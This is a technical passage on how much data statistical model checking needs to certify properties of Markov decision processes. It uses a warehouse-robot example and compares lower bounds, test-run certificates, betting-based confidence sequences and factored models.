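Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, took a different approach to reachability without a deadline. Their algorithm alternates between simulating 10,000 runs and using the data so far to bound the probability of reaching the target. It then uses the bounds to guide the next runs towards the actions that look best. It calculates a lower limit on the probability of each observed transition with Hoeffding's inequality, dividing the permitted error among the transitions and again among the rounds. The lower bound treats the probability left over by these limits as certain failure, and the upper bound treats it as certain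 success.

In one example, an action leads either to the goal or to a dead end. After five trials, four of which ended in the dead end, the margin at 90% confidence is 0.48. The dead end therefore has a probability of at least 0.32, and the upper bound on success drops from 1 to 0.68. In the same example, an earlier algorithm based on delayed Q-learning, which stores values for actions instead of a model, would need more than a billion steps before its first update.

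Ashok and colleagues tested 16 combinations of model and property, some of them games against an opponent, for 30 minutes each on a single processor core. The models had between 7 and 83,153 states. In the black-box tests, the algorithm received only a minimum transition probability. In the grey-box tests, it also received the number of successors for each pair, so it could assign the leftover probability to the best or worst successor. The table gives some of the results.

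| Model | States | Gap between bounds, grey box | Gap between bounds, black box | Steps before the earlier algorithm's first update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ij-3 | 7 | 0 | 0.0017 | 10^2,675 |
| consensus | 272 | 0.009 | 0.17 | 10^338 |
| zeroconf | 670 | 0.00007 | 0.059 | 10^5,998 |
| ij-10 | 1,023 | 0 | 0.54 | 10^17 |
| mdsm-1 | 62,245 | 0.096 | 1 | 10^182,517 |
| firewire | 83,153 | 0.006 | 1 | 10^129,430 |

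The gap was below 0.01 in 15 of the 16 grey-box tests. In the black-box tests, it was below 0.1 in only six, and in five the algorithm gave no information about the result. In several of the larger models, the algorithm therefore produced a usable answer only when it was given the number of successors.

The comparison with the earlier algorithm somewhat exaggerates the progress. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) revises that algorithm and presents it mainly as a proof that such guarantees are possible. Eight of the grey-box tests also ended with a gap of zero. Half an hour of sampling can't reduce a statistical margin to zero, so the answers in these cases must depend almost entirely on which transitions are possible rather than on their probabilities.

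The experiments also don't reduce the worst-case budget. Ashok and colleagues guarantee that the bounds are valid whenever the algorithm stops, but the gap between them may still be 1. They prove that some schedule of simulations reaches any chosen accuracy, but describe the number of simulations it needs as infeasibly large. The good results came from models whose actions have few successors, and in five of them the algorithm needed to explore fewer than half of the states. Systems that keep returning to all their states, including the rare ones, are harder because the algorithm must visit every action that seems to stay inside a group of states a minimum number of times before it can conclude that a run is stuck there. Ashok and colleagues name the rarely visited parts as the next bottleneck.

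## Checking the budget against lower bounds

The budget of 14 trillion samples is for one method, which estimates each distribution from observed frequencies and puts an L1 ball around it. Another method might need less data, but lower bounds limit how much less. That limit depends mainly on whether the owner wants an answer about one property or any property that might come up later.

### Why a distribution over many outcomes is expensive

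Every method needs on the order of n/ε² samples for n outcomes, which is Waggoner's rate. The standard argument, Assouad's method, builds many yes-or-no questions into a single distribution and shows that many of them can't be answered with too few samples.

Suppose 1,000 almost equally likely outcomes are grouped into 500 pairs. In each pair, one outcome has probability 0.001004 and the other 0.000996, and a separate coin toss decides which is which. The pair's total is 0.002 either way, so samples from other pairs give no information about which of its two outcomes is more likely.

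Suppose the analyst draws 7.8 million samples, with about 15,600 landing in each of the 500 pairs. Within a pair, the likelier outcome should lead by about 62, but chance moves the difference between the two counts by about 125 in either direction. The best available rule is to pick the outcome that came up more often. This rule is wrong 31% of the time, so the analyst misjudges about 154 pairs.

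These mistakes set a lower bound on the L1 error. Any estimate of the distribution implies a guess for each pair, namely the arrangement closer to the estimate. The two arrangements are 0.000016 apart in L1 distance, so a wrong guess puts the estimate off by at least 0.000008 on that pair. Over 154 pairs this adds up to 0.0012. Therefore, no method can guarantee an average L1 error of 0.001 from 7.8 million samples.

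Doubling the number of outcomes halves the number of samples each pair receives, so the total has to double. Halving the permitted error halves the difference the analyst has to detect, so detecting it takes four times as many samples.

Observed shares need 640 million samples to reach the same average error, about 80 times as many. Most of this gap probably arises because the argument with pairs is rough, not because observed shares waste samples. With hundreds of thousands of samples per outcome, the shares behave almost like normally distributed measurements, for which no estimator beats the plain average in the worst case.

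Samples from one state-action pair of the robot's model give no information about any other pair, so the full table needs at least 10,000 times 7.8 million samples, or 78 billion. This total grows with S²A, like the budget. If every pair must have a small L1 radius, which the owner never asked for, an analyst can reduce the constants but not the growth with S.

### Planning for any reward named later

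In reward-free learning, the analyst collects runs without knowing the reward and must then find a near-optimal policy for any given reward. An uncertainty set that tightly bounded every policy's value for every reward would let the analyst find such policies.

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this takes at least on the order of S²AH²/ε² runs when the reward at each step can be as high as 1. Their hard models start with a binary tree of known, deterministic moves that lead to n decision states. From each decision state, every action leads to one of 2n final states, where the run stays until the end. The probabilities of reaching each final state are nearly equal, and they are the only unknowns. For the robot's 1,000 states, the construction gives n = 128, with 256 final states.

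One chosen decision state gives a reward of 1, and each final state gives its own reward between 0 and 1 at every remaining step. The final states are almost equally likely from everywhere, so the choice of decision state hardly changes the reward they give. A near-optimal policy therefore has to visit the chosen state at least half the time and pick a good action there. The reward can be built around any of the n decision states, so the analyst has to learn all of them. The final state's reward repeats on the order of H times, so a total error of ε allows an error of only about 4ε/H in a single draw, which produces the factor H².

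The factor of S for each decision state depends on having no limit on the number of rewards. A good policy for one reward reveals only which action has the higher average payment, which is very little information about the probabilities. Jin and colleagues therefore use exponentially many rewards. Good policies for all of them would identify the true probabilities among exponentially many candidates, and gathering that much information takes on the order of n/ε² visits per action. They left open whether the bound holds for a smaller set of rewards chosen in advance.

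The theorem holds even if the transitions and rewards are the same at every step and the learner may return randomised policies that depend on the whole history. It requires at least two actions, S at least a constant times log A, H at least a constant times log S, and ε at most 1/4 and at most H/48. With 100 steps, an ε of 1/4 is 0.25% of the largest possible reward, one-twentieth of the owner's 5%. For the robot, the theorem therefore shows how the required number of runs grows, but it doesn't give a minimum number at the owner's 5%.

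Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, settled the case where transition probabilities change from step to step. The lower bound then rises to S²AH³/ε² runs, which matches the best known algorithms up to logarithms. In their construction, the learner can wait in the initial state, and the reward determines when it should leave. The learner therefore has to know the probabilities at every decision state for on the order of H departure times, which adds a factor of H. The robot's floor doesn't change during a run, so its owner doesn't need these extra runs.

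### Why one known reward costs a factor of S less

If the reward is known in advance, the number of transitions needed grows in proportion to S instead of S². Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012) proved this for discounted rewards and simulator access in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, with a journal version in 2013. Estimating the best achievable value from every state-action pair to within ε takes on the order of SA · log(SA/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ε²) transitions, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

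The proof shows why the factor is missing. The error in the estimated value depends on the transition probabilities only through (P̂ − P)V*, the error in the average of V* over next states. Here P̂ and P are the estimated and true probabilities, and V* is the best achievable value from each state. V* is unknown but does not depend on the samples, so errors in the probabilities of individual next states tend to cancel in the average.

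Suppose the owner has a million samples from 1,000 equally likely outcomes. If the owner names a set of 500 outcomes before seeing the data, the set's observed share typically misses its true probability by 0.0005. If the owner looks at the data and then picks every outcome that came up more often than expected, the observed share is too high by about 0.0126. This error is about 25 times as large, and reducing it to 0.0005 takes about 640 times as many samples.

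Weissman's formula contains the same comparison. Covering N properties chosen in advance requires dividing the permitted error probability by N, which adds ln N to the bracket. Covering 20 properties adds about 3, while covering all 2^1,000 sets of next states adds about 693. This larger term is the one that grows with S.

A safety team with a fixed list of requirements doesn't need enough data to cover every conceivable requirement. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* for runs with transitions that vary by step. If the number of rewards is at most polynomial in S, A and H, on the order of SAH³/ε² runs are enough, compared with S²AH³/ε² for arbitrary rewards. The learner may discover the rewards after collecting the data, but nobody may choose them in response to the data. The result therefore doesn't apply if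 an owner reads the learned model and then writes a new requirement around its weakest estimates.

The linear rate also holds only when ε is small enough, because the full bound has a second term. Ridel and Cohen list this term as S⁴A⁴H⁶/ε for the algorithm of Li and colleagues and reduce it to S²AH⁴/ε in their own. For a model of the robot's size and a tolerance of 5% of the maximum reward, the main term is 400 million runs. The second term is 2 × 10^27 runs in the older bound and 200 trillion in the newer one. Even in the newer bound, the main term is larger only if ε is below 1/(SH), which here is 0.00001 out of a maximum reward of 100. At ordinary tolerances, the number of runs proven sufficient for these algorithms is therefore far higher than the linear rate alone would give.

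### When the reward adds up to at most 1

All the bounds with a factor of H³ or H² in the number of runs allow a reward of up to 1 at every step. A reachability property gives a reward of 1 only once, on success, so its total reward never exceeds 1.

The proof by Azar and colleagues suggests why this removes most of the dependence on the horizon. A run ends in success or failure, so the variance of its outcome is at most 1/4. The variances from the individual steps add up to the variance of the outcome, so over 100 steps they average at most 1/400. A simple analysis allows for the largest possible uncertainty about the outcome at every step. Azar and colleagues instead limit the total variance in a similar way and use Bernstein's inequality, which gives narrower margins when the variance is small. This reduces the power of 1/(1 − γ) in their bound from four to three.

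In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Du and Ji (2020) obtain a similar reduction in runs for any rewards chosen after the data are collected. Their algorithm needs on the order of S²A/ε² runs, with H appearing only inside logarithms, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The robot satisfies their two assumptions: rewards are non-negative and add up to at most 1 in every run, and the transition probabilities are the same at every step.

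Rare states from which the robot can't escape were the main obstacle. If every move has a 0.00001 chance of jamming the robot for the rest of the run, a jam occurs in about 0.1% of runs, and the robot spends an average of 0.05 steps per run jammed. Earlier proofs required data in proportion to this average. In 500 runs, the expected number of jammed steps is 25, but there is a 61% chance of seeing none. Zhang and colleagues show that the analyst can ignore such a state. Since a run is worth at most 1, ignoring the jam changes the result by no more than 0.001.

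The paper also reports an earlier result for one known reward under the same conditions, which requires on the order of SA/ε² + S²A/ε runs. (Elsewhere, the paper gives the second term as S²A.) The S²A/ε term is larger whenever ε exceeds 1/S, as it does for the robot.

Bounds from the two reward conventions are easy to mix up. Many papers assume that the reward at each step is at most 1/H, which also keeps the total at most 1 but rules out a single reward of 1 at the goal. Zhang and colleagues note that a simple conversion from that setting to theirs multiplies the number of runs by H², or 10,000 for the robot.

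### The rates on one scale

The table below scales the total reward to at most 1 and counts single transitions, with 100 transitions per run. It leaves out constants and logarithms, and for discounted rewards it sets 1/(1 − γ) equal to H.

| What the data must support | Do probabilities vary by step? | Order of transitions needed | Value for the robot | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An L1 radius of 2ε/H at every pair | No | S²AH²/ε² | 40 trillion | The simple budget |
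| Any reward named later | No | S²AH/ε² | 400 billion | Jin and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues |
| Any reward named later | Yes | S²AH²/ε² | 40 trillion | Ridel and Cohen |
| A limited list of fixed rewards, main term | Yes | SAH²/ε² | 40 billion | Li and colleagues |
| One known reward, runs from the dock | No | SAH/ε² + S²AH/ε | 20 billion | Reported by Zhang and colleagues |
| One known reward, simulator | No | SAH/ε² | 400 million | Azar and colleagues |

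With its constants included, the simple budget is 14 trillion. This is 35 times the rate for arbitrary later rewards and 35,000 times the rate for one known reward with a simulator. The first ratio grows in proportion to H, and the second grows with S times H.

Such factors are rough because the theorems' constants can be enormous. With a discount factor of 0.99, 10,000 state-action pairs and a tolerance of 1% of the maximum value, the upper bound of Azar and colleagues is 11 trillion transitions and their lower bound is 12 million. Theorists call these bounds matching because they grow at the same rate, but here they differ by a factor of almost a million.

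A direct calculation for the robot gives a more useful figure. Suppose the owner wants to know the best achievable chance of reaching the packing station in time. For each of the 10,000 pairs and 100 possible numbers of remaining steps, the analyst needs the average success probability over next states to within 0.0005. With the 1% chance of error split over these million averages, Hoeffding's inequality requires 38 million samples per pair, or 380 billion in total. This is 37 times fewer than 14 trillion, and it holds even if every state can follow every other.

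Counting the variance over the whole run saves roughly another factor of 100. The result is about 380,000 samples per pair and 3.8 billion in total, some 3,700 times below the simple budget. It omits smaller correction terms, so it is an estimate and not a guarantee. At one move per second, the robot would take about 120 years instead of 450,000. (For a policy that the owner has already chosen, about a thousand test runs would do.)

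The analyst loses this saving by putting the same data into an L1 ball. With 380,000 samples per pair, the L1 radius is 0.061, and the error bound over 100 steps is 0.95. The point estimate would probably be close to the truth, but the robust value from the L1 set would be almost useless. To benefit from the lower rate, the analyst has to build the certificate itself around the property.

### Learning from one long run

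Some systems have neither a simulator nor a reset and produce only one continuous log. Wolfer and Kontorovich (2018), in *Statistical Estimation of Ergodic Markov Chain Kernel over Discrete State Space*, study this case for a Markov chain, which describes the robot under a single fixed policy. They ask how long the log must be to estimate every state's next-state distribution to within ε in L1 distance.

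Two properties of the chain matter besides the number of states. One is π*, the long-run share of time spent in the rarest state. The other is the pseudo-spectral gap γ_ps, which is roughly the reciprocal of the number of steps the chain needs to forget where it started. For ε below 1/32 and γ_ps below 1/8, the log needs at least a constant times

max{ S/(ε²π*), S · ln S/γ_ps }

steps. The first term comes from a chain with one state that is both hard to reach and hard to estimate. That state needs on the order of S/ε² visits, by the same kind of argument as the 500 pairs, and the chain visits it only once in every 1/π* steps. Wolfer and Kontorovich also give a simple estimator, based on counting transitions, that comes within logarithmic factors of the bound if the chain spends similar amounts of time in all its states.

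For 1,000 equally common states and an L1 distance of 0.001, the first term is a trillion steps. If the robot visits its rarest state only once in a million steps, that term is a thousand times larger. Slow mixing adds little at this accuracy. With equally common states, the second term is only about 70 million steps if the chain takes 10,000 steps to mix, and it would exceed the first term only if mixing took more than 100 million steps.

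The owner can estimate both π* and γ_ps from the log itself, with confidence intervals, and so check whether the log is long enough. This requires a chain that can reach any state from any other and settles into stable long-run behaviour, so a log that ends when the robot breaks down does not qualify.

The factor 1/π* comes from requiring an accurate distribution at every state, however rare. Wolfer and Kontorovich point to work by Hao and colleagues, who weight each state's error by how often the chain visits it, which allows bounds without π*. Jin and colleagues likewise leave out states that no policy reaches with appreciable probability.

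### Models that are cheaper than the worst case

The hard models behind the S² rates spread each transition almost evenly over a large share of the states. This construction doesn't apply to a warehouse robot that can end up in at most five places. With five successors, the argument with pairs gives a number of samples per distribution proportional to five, not to S. If the analyst knows the possible successors, the rate for arbitrary later rewards should fall from S²AH/ε² to about 5SAH/ε², or from 400 billion to 2 billion transitions.

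Nearly deterministic models can need even fewer samples. If the owner knows that every action has exactly one possible result, one sample from each pair is enough to fill in the whole table, for a total of 10,000 samples. If results are only nearly certain, their low variance still reduces the number needed. A robot that succeeds in 99% of runs has an outcome variance of about 0.01 instead of the maximum of 0.25, so the main term in the estimate for one known reward falls by a factor of 25. The total falls by less because the correction terms then matter more.

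Steier describes another way to reduce the data needed, in which the number of samples required to find the best policy depends on how far its actions outperform the alternatives. If driving slowly past the walkway is clearly safer than driving fast, a few samples are enough to choose between them. But those samples are too few to tell whether the robot succeeds in 93% or 98% of runs, so a clear gap between actions doesn't reduce the data needed to certify the policy's success rate.

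## Certifying one property instead of the whole model

The data requirements so far apply when the owner still has to find a good policy or wants to know every policy's value. If the owner has already chosen a policy and can let the robot run it, the amount of data needed no longer depends on the number of states.

### Testing one fixed policy

Each run from the dock either reaches the packing station within 100 steps or fails. A run is therefore like one toss of a biased coin, and the policy's success probability is the coin's bias. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of runs needed to estimate it to within ε:

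n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For the robot, this is about 1,060 runs, which contain at most 106,000 moves, or 29 hours of driving. Filling in the full table would take almost 11,000 years, even with only five successors per pair. The formula contains neither S nor A, so a robot with a billion states would need the same number of runs.

Estimating the success rate from test runs also doesn't require the Markov assumption. If the robot's motors heat up during a run and the recorded state leaves out their temperature, a learned table of transitions will be wrong. The share of successful runs is still a valid estimate, as long as the runs are independent and start under the same conditions.

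Hoeffding's inequality holds for any bounded quantity, so it requires somewhat more data than necessary for yes-or-no outcomes. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which contains every success probability reasonably compatible with the observed count, needs about 680 runs in the worst case. If 95% of 1,060 runs succeed, the interval extends from about 0.93 to 0.965.

### When the policy, property or environment changes

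The runs used one policy, so if the owner retrains it, the old results still apply only where the old and new policies behave alike. If the two differ only in states that the old policy reaches in at most 1% of runs, their success probabilities differ by at most 0.01. A larger change requires new runs.

The owner also can't use the same runs to choose a policy and to certify it. If 1,000 policies each succeed half the time and each gets 1,060 runs, the highest observed success rate is typically about 0.55. The simplest solution is to choose a policy first, then certify it with 1,060 fresh runs. Certifying all 1,000 policies together takes about 2,440 runs per policy.

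A new property may need no new runs if the logs contain the whole path of every run, because the analyst can score the same paths again. For 20 properties fixed in advance, 1,660 runs are enough. The original 1,060 runs are enough for every deadline up to 100 steps at once, by the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. But if the logs record only success or failure, the analyst can't use them to check a different property. Runs that stopped after 100 steps give only a lower bound on the probability of success within 200 steps.

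A change in the environment is harder to handle, because the success rate combines the effects of all transitions. If the owner resurfaces 50 cells, an analyst with a model can measure those cells again and keep the other estimates. An analyst with only a success rate has to repeat all the runs, unless the size of the change is known. In that case, the 100-step error bound limits how far the success probability can move.

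### Rare failures

A tolerance of 0.05 is useless for an accident that should happen less than once in a million runs. If n runs produce no accident, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on its probability at confidence 1 − δ is 1 − δ^(1/n), or about 4.6/n at 99% confidence. Certifying a limit of one in a million therefore takes 4.6 million accident-free runs, about 15 years of driving. If one accident occurs, the total rises to 6.6 million runs.

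A model can require less data than test runs here. Suppose the robot enters the walkway only if it slips on three particular moves in a row, each with probability 0.01, which makes the accident probability one in a million. Technicians try each move 15,000 times and see it slip in 1% of trials. Multiplying the upper limits on the three slip probabilities bounds the accident probability at about two in a million, using 45,000 single moves. Getting the same bound from test runs would take at least 2.3 million runs without an accident. The calculation is valid only if the model includes every route to an accident and the recorded state determines the chance of each slip.

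### Estimating a property or estimating a model

If the owner wants the best achievable success probability, counting successful runs isn't enough, because nobody yet knows which policy to run. Meggendorfer and colleagues distinguish between estimating every transition probability as precisely as possible and finding the narrowest valid bounds on the value of one property. Earlier verification tools usually did the first in order to do the second.

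Certifying the whole model can waste data when only one property matters. Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the chance that a die lands on an even number. The analyst can record each throw as even or odd and put a single interval around the chance of even. Alternatively, the analyst can put an interval around the chance of each of the six faces and add up the errors for two, four and six. With Hoeffding's inequality at 90% overall confidence, the second method takes about 14 times as many throws for the same precision.

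In an MDP, graph analysis can identify probabilities that don't affect the property. The simplest case is a state whose value is already certain. If one action always leads to the target, the state's value is 1 and the results of its other actions are irrelevant. A state with no path to the target has value 0.

The next reduction uses end components, which are sets of states and actions within which the robot can stay forever and get from any state to any other. Suppose the robot can drive around a storage bay and never leaves it by accident. It may slip, but it can keep trying until it reaches any exit. Every cell in the bay therefore has the same chance of eventual success, whether the slip probability is 0.1 or 0.4, and only the actions that leave the bay need estimates. This reasoning fails for the owner's property, because each slip uses one of the 100 steps.

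The analyst can also merge a region with complicated internal behaviour but few exits into a single step. In one example from the paper, this replaces more than ten probabilities with two. However, each combination of actions inside the region becomes a separate option, so merging can make the problem larger. For example, four cells with ten actions each and three successors per action have 120 transitions, but merging them could create 10,000 options. With one action per cell, the region has only 12 transitions, and if it has one entrance and two exits, merging leaves a single probability to estimate. If there is a deadline, the analyst also has to estimate how long it takes to cross the region.

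All of these reductions require a grey box, or enough data to establish which transitions exist.

Meggendorfer and colleagues measured how much less data their improvements needed on nine properties, five of which are in the table. They ran the standard method on a fixed set of samples, then applied all their improvements and found how small a part of that set gave equally narrow bounds.

| Benchmark | Gap between bounds | Samples, standard method | Samples, improved method | Saving |
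|---|---|---|---|---|
| zeroconf, with deadline | 0.042 | 61,140 | 455 | 134 times |
| zeroconf | 0.066 | 8,880 | 112 | 79 times |
| firewire, with deadline | 0.075 | 56,160 | 24,732 | 2 times |
| pacman | 0.17 | 1,560 | 99 | 16 times |
| wlan, with deadline | 0.91 | 2,483,520 | 179,046 | 14 times |

Six of the nine savings exceeded a factor of ten. But only the first three rows have bounds within 0.1 of each other, as a tolerance of ±0.05 requires. In the wlan test, the improved method used 2.3 million fewer samples, but its bounds still gave almost no information about the answer.

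Most of the reduction in data comes from knowing which property to certify. When the task was to estimate the whole model, better intervals and structural reductions together cut the data needed by a factor of 1.75 on average and 3.1 at most. Better intervals alone cut it by a factor of about 1.3. An analyst should therefore check the graph of the actual system before expecting a hundredfold reduction.

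### Stopping when the result looks good

Checking an ordinary confidence interval repeatedly is unsafe even for simple test runs, because testing may stop when the results happen to look good. Suppose a robot fails in exactly 1% of runs, and an inspector wants to certify at 99% confidence that it fails in fewer than 1%. By the Clopper–Pearson limit, 459 runs without a failure are enough. The robot has a just under 1% chance of passing this test by luck, which is within the method's error limit. But if one failure occurs, the inspector can continue to 662 runs, where one failure is allowed, and then to 838, where two are. By then the chance of a false certificate has doubled to 2%, and it approaches 100% if the inspector keeps testing indefinitely.

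The law of the iterated logarithm implies that, if sampling continues forever, the error in the observed share, measured in standard errors, exceeds any fixed limit again and again. Kueffner and colleagues use this law to prove that, for some transition probabilities, the usual intervals will, with probability 1, miss the true value at some sample size.

The damage may be small in practice. Kueffner and colleagues could not find an existing tool based on Hoeffding's inequality that reliably gave wrong answers. With a single coin, the Hoeffding margin depends only on the number of tosses, so stopping once the interval is narrow doesn't favor lucky data. In a whole MDP, the gap between the bounds depends on the outcomes, so this reasoning doesn't apply.

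One remedy is to divide the permitted error among the checks, but a poor division can prevent the tool from ever finishing. If the tool checks every 100 runs and halves the permitted error each time, the Hoeffding margin never falls below 0.059. If the permitted error for the i-th check is instead proportional to 1/i², the margin shrinks to zero. With this division, checking a fixed policy after every run takes about 4,530 runs to reach a margin of 0.05, compared with 1,060 for a single check.

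### Testing distributions by betting against them

Confidence sequences are more efficient because they use the fact that successive checks share most of their data. The best-performing method of Kueffner and colleagues, which they call ValueTest, works like a series of bets:

1. Take any candidate distribution over next states and start with a capital of 1.
2. Before each trial, predict the outcome from the earlier trials. Afterwards, multiply the capital by the predicted probability of the actual outcome divided by the candidate's probability of it.
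3. Reject the candidate once the capital exceeds 1/δ.
4. Find the lowest and highest average value of the next state among the candidates that remain.

If the candidate is the true distribution, the expected capital stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the capital ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, no matter when the analyst stops. The analyst doesn't need intervals for individual transition probabilities, so they don't have to split the error allowance among the successors. The search in the fourth step takes little computation because it reduces to finding one unknown number.

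In the earlier example, the robot drove ahead fast 1,280 times beside the walkway, and separate intervals bounded its chance of success between 0.845 and 0.94. The betting test, with predictions that start from equal odds for the three outcomes, gives a range of 0.859 to 0.916 from the same counts. This range is 40% narrower, and it remains valid even if the analyst watched the data to decide when to stop collecting it.

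The test still needs more data when transitions are dense. Its guarantee covers every possible assignment of values to the next states, so the set of remaining distributions still grows with the number of successors. In this calculation, each extra successor adds roughly ½ ln n to the logarithm of the capital needed for rejection. This addition matters little with five successors but dominates with 1,000. The test therefore doesn't achieve the lower rate for one known reward when any state can follow any other.

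Kueffner and colleagues compared 20 methods on 16 models from standard verification collections. They ran each experiment ten times, with a limit of 120 seconds per run. For each model, they divided the number of samples a method needed by the number the best method needed. A method's score is the geometric mean of these ratios across the models. ValueTest scored 1.3. The 2019 algorithm of Ashok and colleagues scored 50, with a bug fixed and the structural reductions added.

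The reported average of 50 times fewer samples comes from that score. In a direct comparison, the older algorithm needed about 38 times as many samples as ValueTest. Part of the difference comes from batching rather than better statistics, because the older algorithm collects runs in batches of at least 100,000 and can stop only at the end of a batch. A similar method with smaller batches and a different sampling strategy scored 22. The best version of the conventional loop scored 5.9, or about 4.5 times as many samples as ValueTest. The models tested were moderately sized, so these factors may not hold for much larger ones.

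### Certifying a policy for environments not yet seen

An owner with many warehouses may want one policy for all of them, including those not yet built. In *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) certify a fixed policy across environments, treating each environment as a random draw from an unknown distribution. They run the policy many times in each sampled environment and calculate a lower bound on its performance there. They then count how many of these bounds meet the required level, and calculate how likely the policy is to meet that level in a new environment. The calculation allows for a few of the bounds being wrong.

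Suppose the policy gets 1,000 runs in each of 200 warehouses. If 950 runs succeed in one warehouse, the lower bound on the success rate there is about 0.92, with a one-in-10,000 chance of error. If all 200 bounds exceed 0.90, the theorem guarantees at 99% confidence that the policy succeeds at least 90% of the time in about 93% of new warehouses. More runs in the same 200 warehouses can't raise the 93% much, because they give no information about other warehouses.

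*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) takes the older approach of learning an interval MDP for each environment and calculating the policy's worst value in it. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues compared this approach with certificates from whole runs on a grid where an agent reaches its goal over one of two slippery bridges, and on a version with many more states and transitions. With the same environments and number of runs, the certificates from whole runs were tighter on both grids. On the larger grid, the interval certificates became much more conservative, while those from whole runs stayed about as close to the measured performance as on the smaller one.

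This is expected because whole runs require only one estimate per environment, while the interval method must split the permitted error across all unknown transitions. Two grids of the same kind confirm the direction of the effect but can't establish how fast the gap grows.

Interval certificates can be tight when data are plentiful. For a drone model with 4,096 states and 86,912 transitions, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker used up to a million runs in each of 300 test environments and combined the counts of transitions known to share a parameter. Their guaranteed success probability was 0.7100, while the true value in the worst sampled environment was 0.7110.

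The two methods make different assumptions:

| | Whole runs | Interval MDP |
|---|---|---|
| State space | Any, including continuous | Finite |
| Possible transitions | Need not be known | Known |
| Properties without a deadline | Only if a longer run can't lower the score | No such restriction |
| A different policy | Needs new runs | Can reuse the data |
| New environments | Same distribution as the sampled ones | Same distribution as the sampled ones |

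The restriction on properties without a deadline matters for safety. A finite run is enough to show that the robot reached the packing station, but no number of finite runs can certify that it will never enter the walkway, because a run that has avoided the walkway for 100 steps may still enter it at step 101. An interval MDP can provide that guarantee if the list of possible transitions is correct.

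### Choosing between test runs and a model

Test runs are enough to certify a property if the owner has named it in advance, won't change the policy, can test under the conditions of use, and can tolerate a failure rate high enough to measure. A developer can still use a model to find the policy, even an inaccurate one, because the certificate depends only on the fresh runs.

A verifier needs a model when the claim covers policies that nobody has run. For example, the owner may want proof that no sequence of operator commands can raise the accident probability above a limit, or that no other policy would do much better than the chosen one. The data for a full table, with five successors per pair, would be enough to test about 900,000 policies separately at 99% joint confidence. The robot has 10^1,000 policies even if its action depends only on the current state, so a verifier can't test them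 all separately.

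## Using independence between state variables in factored models

A full table of transitions takes a lot of data to learn, partly because it treats every state as unrelated to every other. In many systems, each part affects only a few others, and a model built on this structure has far fewer unknown probabilities.

### Counting the unknowns in a network of machines

A factored model describes the state as a list of n variables. Each variable's next value depends on the action and on a few current variables, its parents. Given the current state and action, the next values are independent of one another, so their probabilities multiply:

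P(s′ | s, a) = P₁(s′₁ | parents of 1, a) × … × Pₙ(s′ₙ | parents of n, a)

The standard example is a network of computers. Suppose ten machines form a ring and each is either running or failed. Whether a machine runs at the next step depends on its own current state and those of its two neighbours, so it has three parents. At each step an administrator restarts one machine. This network has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states and 10 actions, so it is almost exactly the same size as the robot example.

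A full table for the network has 10,240 distributions with 10.5 million free probabilities in total. In the factored model, each machine has three parents, which can take eight combinations of values. With ten actions and ten machines, the model has 800 distributions, each with one free probability. If the ring grows to 20 machines and the number of actions stays at ten, the factored model has 1,600 free probabilities and the full table has 11 trillion.

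*Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (Kearns and Koller, 1999) gives a learning algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of these parameters. The algorithm requires a list of every variable's parents and a method for planning in the factored model.

Factoring helps much less with the robot's position, which takes up most of the table, because the next position depends on the current cell. If the battery doesn't affect how the robot moves, the analyst needs 5,000 distributions for position instead of 10,000, but can't split the position further.

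### Dividing the permitted error among the machines

The 100-step rule requires an L1 radius of 0.001 on the distribution over whole next states. Estimates for single machines meet this requirement if their L1 errors sum to at most 0.001, because the joint error is at most that sum. Replacing the true distributions with the estimated ones, one machine at a time, shows why: each replacement changes the joint distribution by at most that machine's L1 error. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025), in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*, credit the sum bound to earlier work by Strehl and extend it to other distances.

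With ten machines, each distribution therefore needs a radius of 0.0001. Weissman's formula, with two outcomes and the 1% chance of error split over 800 distributions, gives 2.4 billion observations per distribution. Each machine has 80 combinations of parent pattern and action, so it needs 80 × 2.4 billion, or about 190 billion, observations. Every transition of the network provides an observation of all ten machines, so the whole network also needs about 190 billion transitions, compared with 15 trillion for the full table.

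This total assumes that all 80 combinations come up equally often for every machine. An analyst with a simulator can arrange this by drawing states and actions at random. In a real network, the machines are running most of the time. If a machine and both its neighbours are down together in only one step in 10,000, collecting the data for that pattern takes 240 trillion steps, more than the full table would need with a simulator. The analyst can accept a larger error for this pattern if no policy brings it about often, as with the robot's rarely reached states.

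Lu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization*, work out when one sample can be used for several variables. Variables can share a sample if they have no parents in common, as can two variables if one's parents include all of the other's. Finding the grouping that needs the fewest samples is a form of the graph-colouring problem. If a few groups are enough, the number of samples needed for a near-optimal policy grows with the size of the largest component instead of the sum of all component sizes.

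Without such sharing, the number of transitions needed grows with the cube of the number of variables. *Provably Efficient Causal Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Systematic Generalization* (2022) gives a bound with this growth for learning a factored model to a fixed L1 error. For the ten machines, the analyst would need 1.9 trillion transitions.

### Why adding radii is wasteful

Even with shared samples, dividing the radius by n multiplies the data needed by n². The sum of the radii covers the case where all the errors shift probability towards the same outcomes. This can happen with machines that almost never fail, but failure probabilities near zero are also easier to estimate. For machines that fail about half the time, the errors largely overlap, and the joint L1 error grows only with the square root of n.

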